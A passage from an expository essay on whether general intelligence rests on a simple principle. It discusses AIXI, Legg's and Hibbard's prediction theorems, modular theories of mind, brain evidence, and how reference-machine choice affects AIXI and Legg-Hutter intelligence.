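Legg remarks that his theorem also holds for measures of complexity that include running time, since flipping a digit takes almost no time. This version matters more for real machines. Suppose a predictor takes a million steps per digit. The program that prints the opposite of its guesses is slightly longer and takes slightly more than a million steps per digit. So a predictor that can learn every sequence printed at that speed by programs of up to n bits must either be about n bits long itself or run more slowly than those programs.

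Legg's short program and the speed priors take the second option. Filan and colleagues describe a more moderate example, which the computer scientist Vladimir Vovk published in 1989. It requires fixing two limits in advance: a polynomial limit on running time and a small limit on program length that grows with the logarithm of the sequence's length. A single polynomial-time predictor then works for every source within both limits, but it may fail on sources that exceed them. The speed prior doesn't require choosing such limits.

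An agent that has to keep up with its surroundings can't always choose to be slower, but this doesn't show that it must be complex. The theorem concerns a predictor that learns *every* sequence of a certain kind, including one constructed to make its predictions wrong. Weather, for example, isn't constructed to defeat the forecaster. The requirement is more realistic when the agent faces an opponent who can study it, as in markets or war.

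Hibbard models this situation as a game between a predictor and an *evader*, a program that receives the predictor's past guesses and wins by printing something the predictor does not guess. He proves that for any computable time limit, some predictor learns to predict every evader that keeps to the limit, and some evader learns to escape every predictor that keeps to it. Each wins by simulating all its possible opponents, so the side with enough extra computing power has the advantage.

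Hibbard also tried a small version with programs that used look-up tables to learn each other's habits. A program's table grew when it won a round and shrank when it lost. Over a broad range of settings, one side eventually took all the resources and kept them. More frequent random moves could prevent this, since neither program could predict them. The programs were very simple, so the experiment illustrates the theorem but provides little evidence about more capable opponents.

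In 2011 Hibbard proposed measuring intelligence by this kind of contest. *Measuring Intelligence and Growth Rate* (2021) separates the general idea, scoring a predictor by how quickly the running times of the opponents it defeats can grow, from Hibbard's "somewhat arbitrary" way of measuring that growth. A short program can score very high on such a scale, because a limit like 2^(2^n) takes only a few symbols to write, but the program needs more and more computing time to reach that score.

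Legg considered limiting only the time it takes to generate a sequence, but rejected this because his short program then makes the problem trivial. He suggested also limiting the predictor's resources and asking how quickly it learns, which he expected to be much harder to analyse.

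## The view that limited resources force elaborate organisation

Some researchers think the only case worth analysing is the one Legg left open, in which the learner itself has limited resources. They hold that intelligence is a way of coping with too little time, memory and information, and that AIXI is defined in a way that removes this problem. Many of them add that coping well takes many specialised parts, which is much harder to defend.

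### Intelligence as coping with scarcity

The computer scientist Pei Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. He means that the system's hardware is finite, that new problems can arrive at any moment with their own deadlines, and that these problems can be about anything. AIXI starts out ignorant of its environment, but it has unlimited computing power and can take as long as it needs over each decision, so by Wang's definition it has no need of intelligence.

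Wang's program NARS (Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System) attaches two numbers to each belief. If the program has data on four ravens, three of them black, "ravens are black" gets a frequency of 3/4 and a confidence of 4/5, where confidence is the amount of evidence divided by that amount plus one. Confidence gets closer to 1 as evidence accumulates but never reaches it, so every belief stays open to revision. NARS also gives each question a priority that fades over time. It spends more time on higher-priority questions and reports the best answer it has found so far.

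Wang's work supports the view that limited resources force some organisation, but not that the organisation must be elaborate. NARS is designed to work with limited resources, yet it applies the same kind of logic to every subject, and Wang treats reasoning, learning and planning as aspects of one process. An agent with little time needs some way to ration it, but a single mechanism might be enough.

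Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", proposed a formal measure of intelligence that includes efficiency. It resembles Legg-Hutter intelligence, but it weights environments and goals by how much they matter in the setting of interest and divides an agent's success by the computing resources the agent uses. AIXI has no meaningful score on such a measure, and AIXItl's score is close to zero.

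Dividing an agent's reward by the computation it uses can rank a simple reflex above a far more capable agent. An agent that earns a reward of 0.9 in a thousand steps scores 0.0009, while a reflex that earns 0.1 in one step scores 0.1, yet few people would call the reflex more intelligent. Measuring how much an agent achieves within a fixed budget, such as a million steps, avoids this problem. But we can't tell from either measure whether the highest-scoring agent will have few parts or many.

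### Many mechanisms instead of one

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, thought that intelligence comes from a large number of simple processes that differ widely from one another. He called this theory the society of mind. "The trick is that there is no trick," he wrote, as quoted in *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to Michael Nielsen's online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*.

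The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby reached a similar position from biology. They compare the mind to a Swiss army knife, with separate tools that evolved for separate problems. In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, Tooby (2015) argues that because the world is vast and brains are tiny, natural selection favoured shortcuts that fit in a brain and still brought large benefits. Each shortcut works by ignoring nearly all the available information, and the information that is safe to ignore differs between judging a facial expression and judging a falling rock. Tooby concludes that there can be no master algorithm for general intelligence, and that a mind becomes more general by adding more narrow programs.

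A mind made of many narrow programs also needs a way to coordinate them. Tooby points out that something has to determine which program to use when, translate between programs that store information in different forms, and settle conflicts between them. Tooby once experienced such a conflict halfway up a cliff in the Sierra, when the terror of falling interfered with getting to safety. So even on this view, a mind needs some machinery that isn't specific to any one subject.

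Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, called intelligence "the complex expression of a complex set of principles". His later writing puts more stress on how much people could come to understand about intelligence. In 2002 he drew a comparison with the heart, which is specialised for supplying oxygen to the rest of the body, not for a task in the outside world such as chasing prey. A body can't work without a heart, whereas a Swiss army knife that loses one blade is still useful. Yudkowsky thought that the parts of a mind depend on each other as organs do, which is a stronger claim about organisation than the one implied by comparing the mind to a Swiss army knife.

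Yudkowsky blamed "physics envy" for the repeated failure of AI projects that looked for one key idea, such as logic or parallel processing. He answered Hutter's example of quantum electrodynamics by pointing out that the theory doesn't explain how to build a bicycle, since you would still have to know which atoms to use and where to put them.

The bicycle example is a good reply to anyone who thinks AIXI's equation is nearly a design, but it doesn't show that a design has to be complicated, since a bicycle has few parts. Yudkowsky also warned against relying on methods, such as neural networks, that need no existing complexity to get started. He called them generic but not general. Large language models, which come from a generic training method, have since made that warning look too strong.

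### What the no-free-lunch theorems imply

The no-free-lunch theorems seem to offer a mathematical reason for having many tools. David Wolpert and William Macready published the version for search problems in 1997. In a small example, three closed boxes each hold a coin or nothing, which makes eight possible arrangements. Someone opens the boxes one at a time until they find a coin. In four of the eight arrangements the first box opened has a coin, in two the search takes two boxes, in one it takes three, and the last has no coin.

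These numbers are the same whichever box the searcher opens first, even if the searcher uses what is in one box to choose the next. A method designed to avoid coins therefore finds them as quickly, on average, as one designed to find them. Wolpert and Macready proved that in every finite problem of this kind, all methods that never look in the same place twice do equally well on average if all possible arrangements count equally.

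So a learner has to assume something about its world, but the theorem does not imply that it needs many or long assumptions. AIXI needs only one, that short programs are more likely.

Tooby's iron law is that whatever makes a mind clever about one thing makes it stupid about others. The no-free-lunch theorems sound similar but give the law only weak support, because the losses they guarantee can fall entirely on worlds without any pattern, which make up nearly all possible worlds. A learner that never meets such a world loses nothing by doing badly there. A better argument for the law is that space is limited. Memory that a brain uses for faces isn't available for anything else, whether or not the theorems hold.

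The theorem also counts only how many boxes the searcher opens, not how long the searcher thinks between them. It therefore doesn't cover computing time, which causes most of AIXI's problems.

### What Blum's speedup theorem implies

Blum's *speedup theorem* of 1967 does concern computing time, and it comes closer to proving that better methods must be longer. It shows that some problems have no fastest program. For any speedup that a program can calculate, there is a yes-or-no problem for which every program can be beaten by at least that much. With an exponential speedup, for example, if one program for the problem takes 2^t steps on an input, another takes at most t, except on a finite number of inputs. A third program then beats the second by the same margin, and so on forever.

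There are only finitely many programs of any given length, so an endless series of different programs must include longer and longer ones. Continual improvement on Blum's problems therefore requires programs whose length grows without limit.

Blum constructed these problems for the purpose, however, and nobody has shown that recognising a face or planning a journey is one of them. Each successive program may also become faster only on larger inputs than the one before, so one fixed program may be good enough for someone who only cares about inputs up to a certain size.

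Salamon and colleagues draw a different conclusion from Blum, that no procedure can speed up every computation. They suggest there may be no quicker way to predict the outcome of some physical processes than to let them run. That may well be true, but Blum's problems are different because they always have a faster program.

### Whether algorithms grow more complicated as they improve

AI safety researchers have argued about much the same question under the name "realism about rationality". According to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the debate, the researcher Richard Ngo introduced the phrase in September 2018, and people still disagree about exactly what is in dispute.

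Ngo compared momentum with evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum in a precise equation. Fitness is just as important to biology, but nobody can write a short equation that gives an organism's fitness from its basic traits, because it depends on the organism's whole body, its genes and its surroundings. Realists about rationality expect intelligence to be like momentum, but Ngo expected it to be more like fitness. Ngo did not accept AIXI as a counterexample, considering it brute force and no more a simple and powerful theory of intelligence than physics is of biology.

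Some of Ngo's opponents accepted the comparison with fitness but denied that it helped his case. Biologists have a mathematical theory of natural selection, even though they can't calculate the fitness of a particular badger from first principles. A theory of intelligence could be just as useful without predicting what any particular mind will do. In a 2025 comment on Altair's *Agent foundations* (2025), Ngo said his position had changed dramatically and endorsed something very close to the realism he had criticised.

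The most concrete argument in the debate was that algorithms don't get simpler as they get better. In matrix multiplication, for example, the schoolbook method fits in a few lines, and the number of steps it takes grows as the matrix size raised to the power 3. Volker Strassen's 1969 method lowers that exponent to about 2.81. It multiplies two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight, and applies the same procedure to blocks of larger matrices. Later methods reached 2.37 but were far more intricate. If even such a well-defined problem takes more and more ingenuity to solve faster, the argument went, intelligence could hardly be easier.

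A defender of realism replied that either some fairly simple method would be the best or better methods would keep getting longer forever, and that mathematicians could hope to prove which. Many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2.

In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, as Maier (2026) explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. OpenAI had shown in October that 9/4 was achievable, but without constructing the algorithms. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) then gave an explicit way to construct them.

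Pass's recipe has the same form as Strassen's. It multiplies blocks of a fixed size with fewer multiplications than usual and repeats the trick on larger tables. The block rule depends on a whole number c, and the recipe can reach any exponent above

(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c)

For c = 10 this is about 2.367, already slightly better than the record before OpenAI's work. For c = 100 it is about 2.261, and for c = 1,000 about 2.251. As c grows, it approaches 9/4.

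One set of instructions generates the whole endless series of better algorithms, and moving to a better one mostly means changing a number. The example therefore no longer supports the claim that better algorithms are more complicated, if complexity is measured by description length. However, Pass calls the constants in their running time "enormous", and the algorithms would be too slow to be practical on any table that fits in a computer.

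The programs that multiply matrices quickly in practice combine several methods, choose between them by the size of the matrix, and arrange the work to suit the memory of a particular chip. This is better evidence that limited resources force elaborate organisation than the exponents in theoretical running times are. Getting an answer within a millisecond takes a long list of special cases, which someone who cares only about very large n can avoid by using a simple method.

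### A world bigger than the agent

AIXI can represent every computable world, whereas a real agent is a small part of one world. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's *big world hypothesis* (2024) starts from this difference. An agent much smaller than its world can't store the best policy for all of it, so it does better to keep learning what it needs now and let older knowledge go. For example, a courier with a poor memory might reasonably learn the streets of each new district and forget those of the last.

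Researchers usually model limited resources by giving the agent an artificial limit, such as a cap on memory. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, derive the limit from the fact that the agent is part of its world. Their example is the Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells. Each cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its eight neighbours. Despite these simple rules, the grid can imitate any computer, so the agent can be a patch of cells running a program that takes in observations, updates its memory and produces actions.

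However large the agent is, it is bounded, because it is a finite patch with finitely many states in an infinite grid. Predicting further ahead is also harder. A cell's colour after one step depends on a square of 9 cells, after two steps on 25, and after a hundred steps on 40,401. In Hutter's setting, by contrast, both the environment and AIXI are unbounded.

Lewandowski and colleagues then propose *interactivity* as a goal for such an agent. An agent has high interactivity if its future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past experience. Repeating one action forever scores low because the behaviour is too simple, and acting on coin flips scores low because the past doesn't help to predict it. They prove that the agent's capacity limits its interactivity. The agent has to divide that capacity between behaving in more complex ways and predicting its own behaviour better.

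AIXI eventually stops exploring, but in this setting an agent that stops learning is never optimal. This is partly because the chosen goal, interactivity, rewards an agent for continuing to change. An agent whose only goal was to get coins from a box with two buttons might reasonably stop learning once it knew which button dispensed them.

The hypothesis gives good reason to expect bounded agents to keep adapting, but much less reason to expect them to have many specialised parts. In Lewandowski and colleagues' experiments, ordinary deep networks had difficulty sustaining interactivity, while deep linear networks, which can only add up weighted inputs however many layers they have, did better as they grew. The simpler kind of network therefore did better in a big world, at least on this task.

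### Brain size

Brains evolved under limits on energy, space and time, so they are the natural place to look for the effects of those limits. If intelligence rests on general principles, evolution should be able to increase it just by adding more copies of existing structures. In support, Salamon and colleagues cite studies that found a link between brain size and ability within humans, within rats and across species.

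Among humans, brain volume correlates modestly with intelligence. Michael McDaniel's 2005 meta-analysis estimated the correlation at 0.33. A larger meta-analysis by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues in 2015 estimated it at 0.24, which means that differences in brain volume are associated with only about 6% of the variation in test scores.

Yudkowsky's 2002 paper contains a good reason not to read much into this figure either way. Suppose an eye needed five independent genes, for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, and each was present in 20% of people. Only one person in 3,125 would have a complete eye. Complicated machinery can therefore evolve only if nearly everyone in the species has all of it, so individuals differ in comparatively minor ways. Human brains would vary in simple ways, such as size, whether their shared design was simple or very complicated.

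Comparisons between species avoid this problem, because whole designs can differ. Robert Deaner and colleagues found in 2007 that among non-human primates, overall brain size predicts cognitive ability better than brain size relative to the body. This is some of the best evidence for the simple view, because it suggests that more of the same tissue improves ability across many kinds of task. Someone who believes in specialised parts can answer that a bigger primate brain has bigger versions of all the parts.

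The pattern is much weaker outside the primates. An elephant's brain has about three times as many neurons as a human's, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a region best known for coordinating movement. Crows, whose brains are about the size of a walnut, do as well as apes on some reasoning tests. So the way a brain arranges its neurons matters a good deal, and size is a poor guide to that.

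### Intelligence that evolved more than once

Complex learning evolved separately in cephalopods (octopuses and their relatives), crows, parrots, elephants and primates. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was something like a flatworm. Salamon and colleagues infer that complex learning evolves fairly easily once a flatworm's nervous system exists. They caution, citing the economist Robin Hanson, that nervous systems themselves may have needed an extremely unlikely accident. We would not notice how unlikely it was, because observers exist only on worlds where it happened.

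Something can be easy to evolve without being simple, though. Eyes with lenses also evolved several times, and they have many parts that have to fit together. The lineages that evolved intelligence separately also have very different nervous systems. An octopus has roughly 500 million neurons, most of them in its arms, and birds lack the layered cortex that mammals have. This evidence fits both the view that a general principle works in many kinds of hardware and the view that there are many different ways to build a clever animal.

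Human strengths and weaknesses are clearer evidence for specialisation. People find their way home and recognise friends without effort but struggle to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads, although the multiplication needs far less computation. Salamon and colleagues follow the psychologist Steven Pinker in suggesting that people manage abstract problems by borrowing older abilities, such as by picturing a quantity as a length. They conclude that specific abilities evolve more easily than general-purpose thinking, and that several together can approximate general intelligence. This is a considerable concession, since on balance they favour simple principles.

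### Specialised regions

Minsky's main evidence was that the brain has hundreds of structurally different regions, many of them clearly linked to particular mental activities. Nielsen adds that every culture has features such as music, dance, verbs and swear words, which suggests that some quite specific behaviour is built in.

Nielsen doesn't think this settles the matter, because one principle can produce many different-looking results. Comets, planets and tides seemed to have little in common until Newton explained them all with gravity. In Nielsen's best example from the brain, reported in 2000, a team under Mriganka Sur rerouted signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. In an ordinary visual area, small groups of neurons each respond to a particular orientation, forming an orderly map. A similar but messier map developed in the ferrets'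 hearing area, and the animals could learn to use that area to respond to flashes of light.

The experiment shows that a brain region's function depends partly on the input it receives. As Nielsen says, the experiment tested only crude aspects of vision. Both areas are also part of the cortex, so the result doesn't show whether the cerebellum or the hippocampus, which is essential for forming memories, works on the same principles.

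Yudkowsky cites evidence from patients with brain damage that the brain region for recognising faces, which looks highly specialised, may be involved in any very fine visual expertise. If so, it falls somewhere between a tool for one job and a general-purpose learner. Some sceptics of simple intelligence go further and argue that people become good at chess or typing by growing new specialised circuits. On that account, the general part of a human mind is whatever builds the specialised parts, and it could be short to describe even though everything it builds is elaborate.

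### The information in the genome

The genome limits the length of the inherited part of the description. Nielsen starts from the roughly 125 million base pairs of DNA at which humans and chimpanzees differ. Each base pair has four possible values, so it takes two bits to specify, for a total of 250 million bits. Nielsen assumes that about half of these concern the brain. That leaves 125 million bits, or about 16 megabytes, which is as much information as 25 million words of English.

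Describing the wiring of an adult brain takes far more information. Nielsen assumes 100 trillion connections, with ten numbers for each, and gets about 70 quadrillion bits, roughly half a billion times as much. The genome therefore can't list the connections. It can only specify a general plan and some rules for growth and learning, which Nielsen thinks a group of people could eventually understand.

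This is a strong argument against inferring from the number of connections that the principles behind a brain must be hopelessly complex, but a weak one for a principle that fits on one line. Sixteen megabytes is a large program, and it covers only the difference between humans and chimpanzees, which are capable thinkers themselves. The whole human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, or 750 megabytes, and it builds a brain only with the help of a living cell, a womb and years of experience. But much of the DNA may have no effect on thinking, so the part that matters could be far smaller than 16 megabytes.

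Nielsen himself doesn't expect anyone to find a program of under a thousand lines that matches human intelligence, but he thinks researchers should work as though one existed, because optimists try more things. He quotes the mathematician Jack Schwartz, who was asked for his opinion during a shouting match about AI in the 1980s and said that some of the promised developments might be "one hundred Nobel prizes away".

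## The view that AIXI's simplicity depends on the language of description

AIXI's one-line equation does not specify an agent until someone chooses the reference machine, the U in the formula, just as a genome can build a brain only inside a living cell that reads it. The usual reply, that the choice hardly matters because any universal machine can simulate any other, works well for a predictor but not for an agent that acts.

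### Why prediction survives a change of machine

The emulator argument has an exact form, the *invariance theorem*. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

The constant is the length of the shortest program that makes U behave like V, and it is the same for every x. Legg and Hutter expect it to be small for "reasonable" machines.

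This limits how much a change of machine can harm Solomonoff induction, because the upper bound on its total squared error is proportional to Kolmogorov complexity. Moving to a machine that adds 1,000 bits to every program raises that bound by about 350 over the whole infinite sequence.

Much depends on which machines count as reasonable, though. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller considers a record of a million coin flips, which an ordinary machine fed with random bits would print with a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). He then defines a second machine that prints the record if a program starts with 0, and runs the rest of the program on the ordinary machine if it starts with 1. This machine is also universal, but it prints the record more than half the time when fed with random bits. It seems contrived, yet nothing in the theory makes it a worse choice than the ordinary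 machine.

The choice of language also affects everyday predictions. After ten 0s in a row, most people expect another 0. Neth points out that a Python program can print 0s forever in two lines, while printing ten 0s followed by 1s takes about six. But in a language with a basic instruction for "ten 0s, then 1s", the second program could be shorter, and Solomonoff induction might predict a 1. More data will eventually correct a mistake like this, because the method receives the next digit whatever it predicted.

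### Why an agent may never recover

An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so a bad prior can stop it from ever collecting the evidence that would correct the prior. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter construct two such priors and conclude that no invariance theorem can hold for AIXI.

The *indifference prior* leaves AIXI with no reason to choose one action over another. Suppose AIXI has two buttons, left and right, and a lifetime of m cycles. The new machine treats the first m bits of every program as instructions for whether to swap the buttons in each cycle. It then runs the rest of the program on the ordinary machine, with the resulting presses as input. Every combination of swaps is equally likely, so whatever AIXI presses, the environment is equally likely to receive any sequence of lefts and rights.

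In the earlier two-cycle example, every policy would earn one coin on average. Seeing whether the first press paid wouldn't help predict whether the machine will swap the second. All policies are optimal, so AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter concede that this machine is unnatural. It has no programs of m bits or fewer, and the trick stops working if someone extends AIXI's lifetime without changing the machine.

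The *dogmatic prior* is more worrying because it can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy, such as "always press left". Leike and Hutter define a "hell" environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture of environments as long as the agent follows the policy. The first time the agent does anything else, its reward drops to 0 permanently. They then combine hell with the ordinary mixture in the ratio 1 to ε, where ε is small. If ε is 0.01, hell gets about 99% of the weight.

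While AIXI keeps pressing left, hell and the ordinary mixture predict the same coins, so nothing AIXI sees can shift the weight between them, and hell still has 99% after a million presses. Suppose the most AIXI could earn from now on is 1. Pressing right earns nothing if hell is real and at most 1 if it isn't, so its expected value is at most 0.01. AIXI will therefore press left as long as it expects to earn more than 0.01 that way. If left really pays half a coin and right really pays a full coin, AIXI may get only half the available reward for its whole life.

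Orseau had already shown that AIXI eventually stops exploring, whatever its prior. The dogmatic prior can prevent it from exploring at all, and can also make it predict badly. If AIXI earns a coin for each digit it predicts correctly, a dogmatic prior can keep it following a policy that gets only every third digit right, which is worse than guessing. This doesn't happen if AIXI cares only about the next coin, because it then loses almost nothing by abandoning the policy whenever the policy would give the wrong digit.

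The change of machine that causes this can be tiny. With ε at 0.01, a program that runs on the ordinary machine needs only about seven extra bits to run on the dogmatic one. Those bits raise the limit on a predictor's total squared error by about 2.4, but the same change can make an agent lose nearly all the reward it could have earned.

### Intelligence scores that depend on the machine

Like AIXI, Legg-Hutter intelligence depends on a reference machine, and AIXI is guaranteed the top score only if both use the same one. Leike and Hutter prove that an AIXI built on a different machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. They choose a computable policy with a very low score and give AIXI a dogmatic prior that makes it follow that policy.

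Someone can also keep AIXI fixed and choose the machine that sets the measure's weights so that AIXI scores badly. Suppose AIXI would press left first. Some machine assigns 99.9% of the weight to an environment that gives the full reward forever if the first press is right, and nothing if it is left. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts with right scores at least 0.999. By a similar construction, an agent that does nothing can come within any chosen margin of the highest possible score.

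Pareto optimality doesn't set AIXI apart, because every policy has it. AIXI still earns the highest expected reward under its own prior, but that prior depends on the choice of universal Turing machine, and with the right choice an agent that never learns also earns the highest expected reward. Leike concludes that AIXI is a "relative" theory of intelligence, and that this seriously challenges Hutter's expectation that AIXI would be universally optimal.

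In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Alexander (2019) raises a further objection that applies even if everyone agrees on an ordinary machine. An agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in environments with a Kolmogorov complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. Most of the tasks people associate with intelligence probably also exceed 100 bits.

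Short environments count for so much because the weights can't add up to more than 1, so the total weight for each length has to shrink as the length grows. If all the environments of n bits together had a weight of 1/(n(n + 1)), for example, those above 100 bits would share about 1% of the total. But the figure of 100 bits also depends on the machine. For a lifetime of m cycles, the machine behind the indifference prior has no programs of m bits or fewer, so if m is 100 or more, every environment lies above Alexander's 100-bit line.

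Alexander proposes comparing two agents by an election in which each environment votes for the agent that earns more there, regardless of the margin or the length of the environment's program. But with infinitely many voters, someone has to specify which sets of voters are large enough to win. Mathematicians can prove that suitable specifications exist, but they can't write one down. Different specifications can also rank the same two agents differently, so the proposal replaces the arbitrary choice of a description language with an arbitrary choice of specification.

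### What the one line leaves out

Leike and Hutter prove that for any policy with a finite lifetime, some reference machine U makes AIXI follow exactly that policy. Even if the policy were a table of a billion arbitrary entries, the equation would still fit on one line, because all the detail would be in U. A fair count of AIXI's description length therefore has to include U.

This count stays low if the machine is simple. In 1996 the mathematician Yurii Rogozhin published a universal Turing machine with only 22 instructions. A machine built to strongly favor a billion arbitrary entries takes about a billion bits to describe, so it is not simple.

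Requiring a short machine rules out elaborate hidden policies but not simple, stupid ones, so it doesn't guarantee sensible behaviour. Leike and Hutter estimate that the dogmatic machine takes about as many bits to describe as the ordinary machine, the policy and ε combined. "Always press left" is a very short policy, so a machine that is dogmatic about it is nearly as simple as the ordinary one.

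The length of a machine's description depends on the language used, and the choice of language can't be settled in principle. This matters less in practice, because a program of modest size can translate between the languages programmers actually use, so a definition that is short in one can't take up gigabytes in another. AIXI is far simpler than a brain by every ordinary way of counting, though it is not simple in any absolute sense.

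### The search for a natural machine

The problem would be much smaller if some machines were objectively more natural than others. Müller tried to measure naturalness by how easily machines imitate one another. His contrived machine needs only one extra bit to imitate the ordinary one, while the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the contrived one. He imagined a random walk among universal machines, in which each step feeds the current machine a random bit and moves to whatever machine it then imitates. If the walk spent a stable share of its time at each machine, that share would measure how natural the machine is.

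Müller proved that no such stable shares exist. There is an endless chain of machines in which each one imitates the next with a probability that quickly approaches 1, so the walk can continue along the chain forever without returning. He compares this to a computer virus that keeps making slightly modified copies of itself. Stable shares exist for some restricted sets of machines, but someone has to choose the set.

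A deeper obstacle is that anyone can relabel a machine's outputs. For example, a new machine could print a single 0 wherever the old one printed the record of a million coin flips, and that record wherever the old one printed a single 0. If we relabel every machine's outputs this way, each machine can imitate the others as easily as before, so a test based only on imitation can't identify the natural labels. Müller argues that every other attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will fail for the same reason.

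Hutter has suggested accepting only machines that a short program can imitate on some agreed reference machine. Leike and Hutter also consider requiring the reverse, that a short program on the accepted machine can imitate the reference machine, but point out that neither rule settles how to choose the reference machine. Both rules would also accept a machine that is dogmatic about "always press left", since short programs are enough for imitation in each direction.

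Requiring symmetry is more promising. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) considers environments that can punish as well as reward, and shows that certain symmetries in Kolmogorov complexity make Legg-Hutter intelligence symmetric. An agent that ignores its rewards then scores zero. This rules out machines that give a high score to an agent that does nothing, though probably not all the machines that favour a crude policy that does respond to rewards.

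### Exploring whatever the prior

Another reply is to replace the agent with one that uses Thompson sampling, which follows the best policy for one randomly picked environment at a time. This agent can escape the dogmatic prior. If hell has 99% of the weight, about one pick in a hundred will be another environment. If the best policy there involves pressing right, the agent presses right, and a single coin afterwards rules out hell for good.

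A Thompson sampling agent's eventual success doesn't depend on its starting weights, as long as they are all positive, so an agent with a short definition can overcome a bad choice of reference machine. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) also proves that the total reward the agent loses through its mistakes grows more slowly than time, if the environment always allows recovery from mistakes and the discounting meets some conditions.

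But how long the agent takes to succeed still depends on the machine. If hell has all but a millionth of the weight, the agent needs about a million picks, on average, before it tries anything else. And if hell is real, trying something else ends all reward. Leike, using a formulation from the philosopher Toby Ord, says that an agent either gets caught in a trap or isn't asymptotically optimal. An agent in a trap counts as optimal because every action available to it is equally bad. Anyone who has to act well within a limited time still needs sensible starting weights.

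### Neth's dilemma

Supporters of Solomonoff induction appeal to convergence to answer worries about the choice of machine, and to approximation to answer worries about computability. Neth argues that they can't use both answers.

Predictions from different versions of the universal prior converge because each version gives some weight to every sequence that another version gives weight to. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962 implies that the predictions of two such priors will almost certainly converge as both receive more of the same data.

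But by the diagonal argument, every computable predictor gives zero probability to some computable sequence. Two approximations can rule out different sequences, and the theorem then no longer applies. For example, one predictor might treat every digit as a fair coin flip, while another gives 0 a probability of 1 every time. If the data is all 0s, their probabilities for the next 0 will stay at one half and 1, however much data they receive.

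One possible defence is to allow only approximations that rule out the same sequences. But all of them would then be unable to learn some computable patterns, and the universal prior's main attraction was that it could learn any computable pattern. Another is that the approximations are only tools, and that a person's real starting weights are the incomputable ones. Neth doubts that any physical agent could have such weights, since a computer could imitate the process behind everything the agent does.

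The dilemma is sound, but it shows only that agreement isn't guaranteed on *every* computable sequence. Both of the speed priors Filan and colleagues studied make very few mistakes on sequences that a program can generate in polynomial time, so two such predictors must agree on nearly every digit of these sequences, even if they use different ordinary machines. The problem is worse for AIXI than for a predictor, because Leike and Hutter's results rule out the appeal to convergence even when computing power is unlimited.

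### Whether complexity is an illusion

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023), the computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett draws much broader conclusions from Leike and Hutter's work. He starts from the fact that a program does nothing until some hardware or interpreter runs it, and infers that any claim about the intelligence of software alone is subjective. He calls treating software as separate from what runs it *computational dualism*, after Descartes, who thought that an immaterial mind controlled the body through the pineal gland. Bennett instead describes the agent as part of its environment from the beginning.

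This is a fair criticism of anyone who discusses AIXI without naming a machine. It doesn't make software intelligence subjective in general, because a program's behaviour is definite once its interpreter is specified. A chess program chooses the same moves on any computer that runs its instructions correctly and gives it enough time.

In *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, Bennett (2024) argues that complexity is a product of the vocabulary we use to describe things. If a language had a separate word for every possible fact, any rule could be expressed in one word, and all rules would be equally simple. Simple rules still tend to work better in practice, which Bennett attributes to evolution and human designers favouring vocabularies that express widely useful rules briefly. Simplicity and success are then correlated without one causing the other, just as people who travel by ambulance die more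 often because they were already badly injured.

Calling complexity an "illusion" still seems too strong. No brain or computer could store a word for every possible fact, and any agent with a smaller vocabulary needs more words for some rules than for others. Bennett's argument shows that complexity is relative to a vocabulary, but it can still be a real constraint on any agent that has to use one.

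Bennett replaces simplicity with *weakness*. A rule's weakness is the number of full or partial descriptions of a situation, among those the vocabulary allows, that are compatible with it. "All things are blue crabs" is short but not weak, since it rules out nearly everything. *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (Bennett, 2023) gives a small example in which two rules fit the same data. A learner that prefers short rules picks the one with a single condition, which is compatible with two of the six possible descriptions. A learner that prefers weak rules picks the one with two conditions, which is compatible with four. Bennett proves that preferring the weakest rule gives the best chance of success on new cases if all tasks are equally likely.

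Bennett also tested the idea on binary addition and multiplication. Each problem was a string of eight digits, four for the input and four for the output, which gives 16 strings for each operation. The program received 4 to 14 of these strings as examples and had to find a rule for filling in one missing digit, always in the same position. It produced the weakest rule and the shortest rule that fitted the examples. A rule succeeded only if it reproduced all 16 strings exactly. He ran 75 to 256 trials for each number of examples.

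| Operation | Examples seen | Weakest rule succeeded | Shortest rule succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 11% | 10% |
| Addition | 10 | 27% | 13% |
| Addition | 14 | 68% | 24% |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% | 1% |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% | 8% |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% | 21% |

In Bennett's summary of these results, the weakest rule succeeded at 110 to 500% of the shortest rule's rate. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* calls this a "110 - 500% improvement", but 110% of a rate is only a 10% improvement. The 500% comes from comparing success rates of 5% and 1%, or roughly thirteen successes with three. With 14 examples, where the results are more reliable, the weakest rule succeeded two to three times as often as the shortest. The gap is much smaller if partly correct answers count. For multiplication with 14 examples, the weakest rule recovered 96% of the strings on average and the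 shortest 93%.

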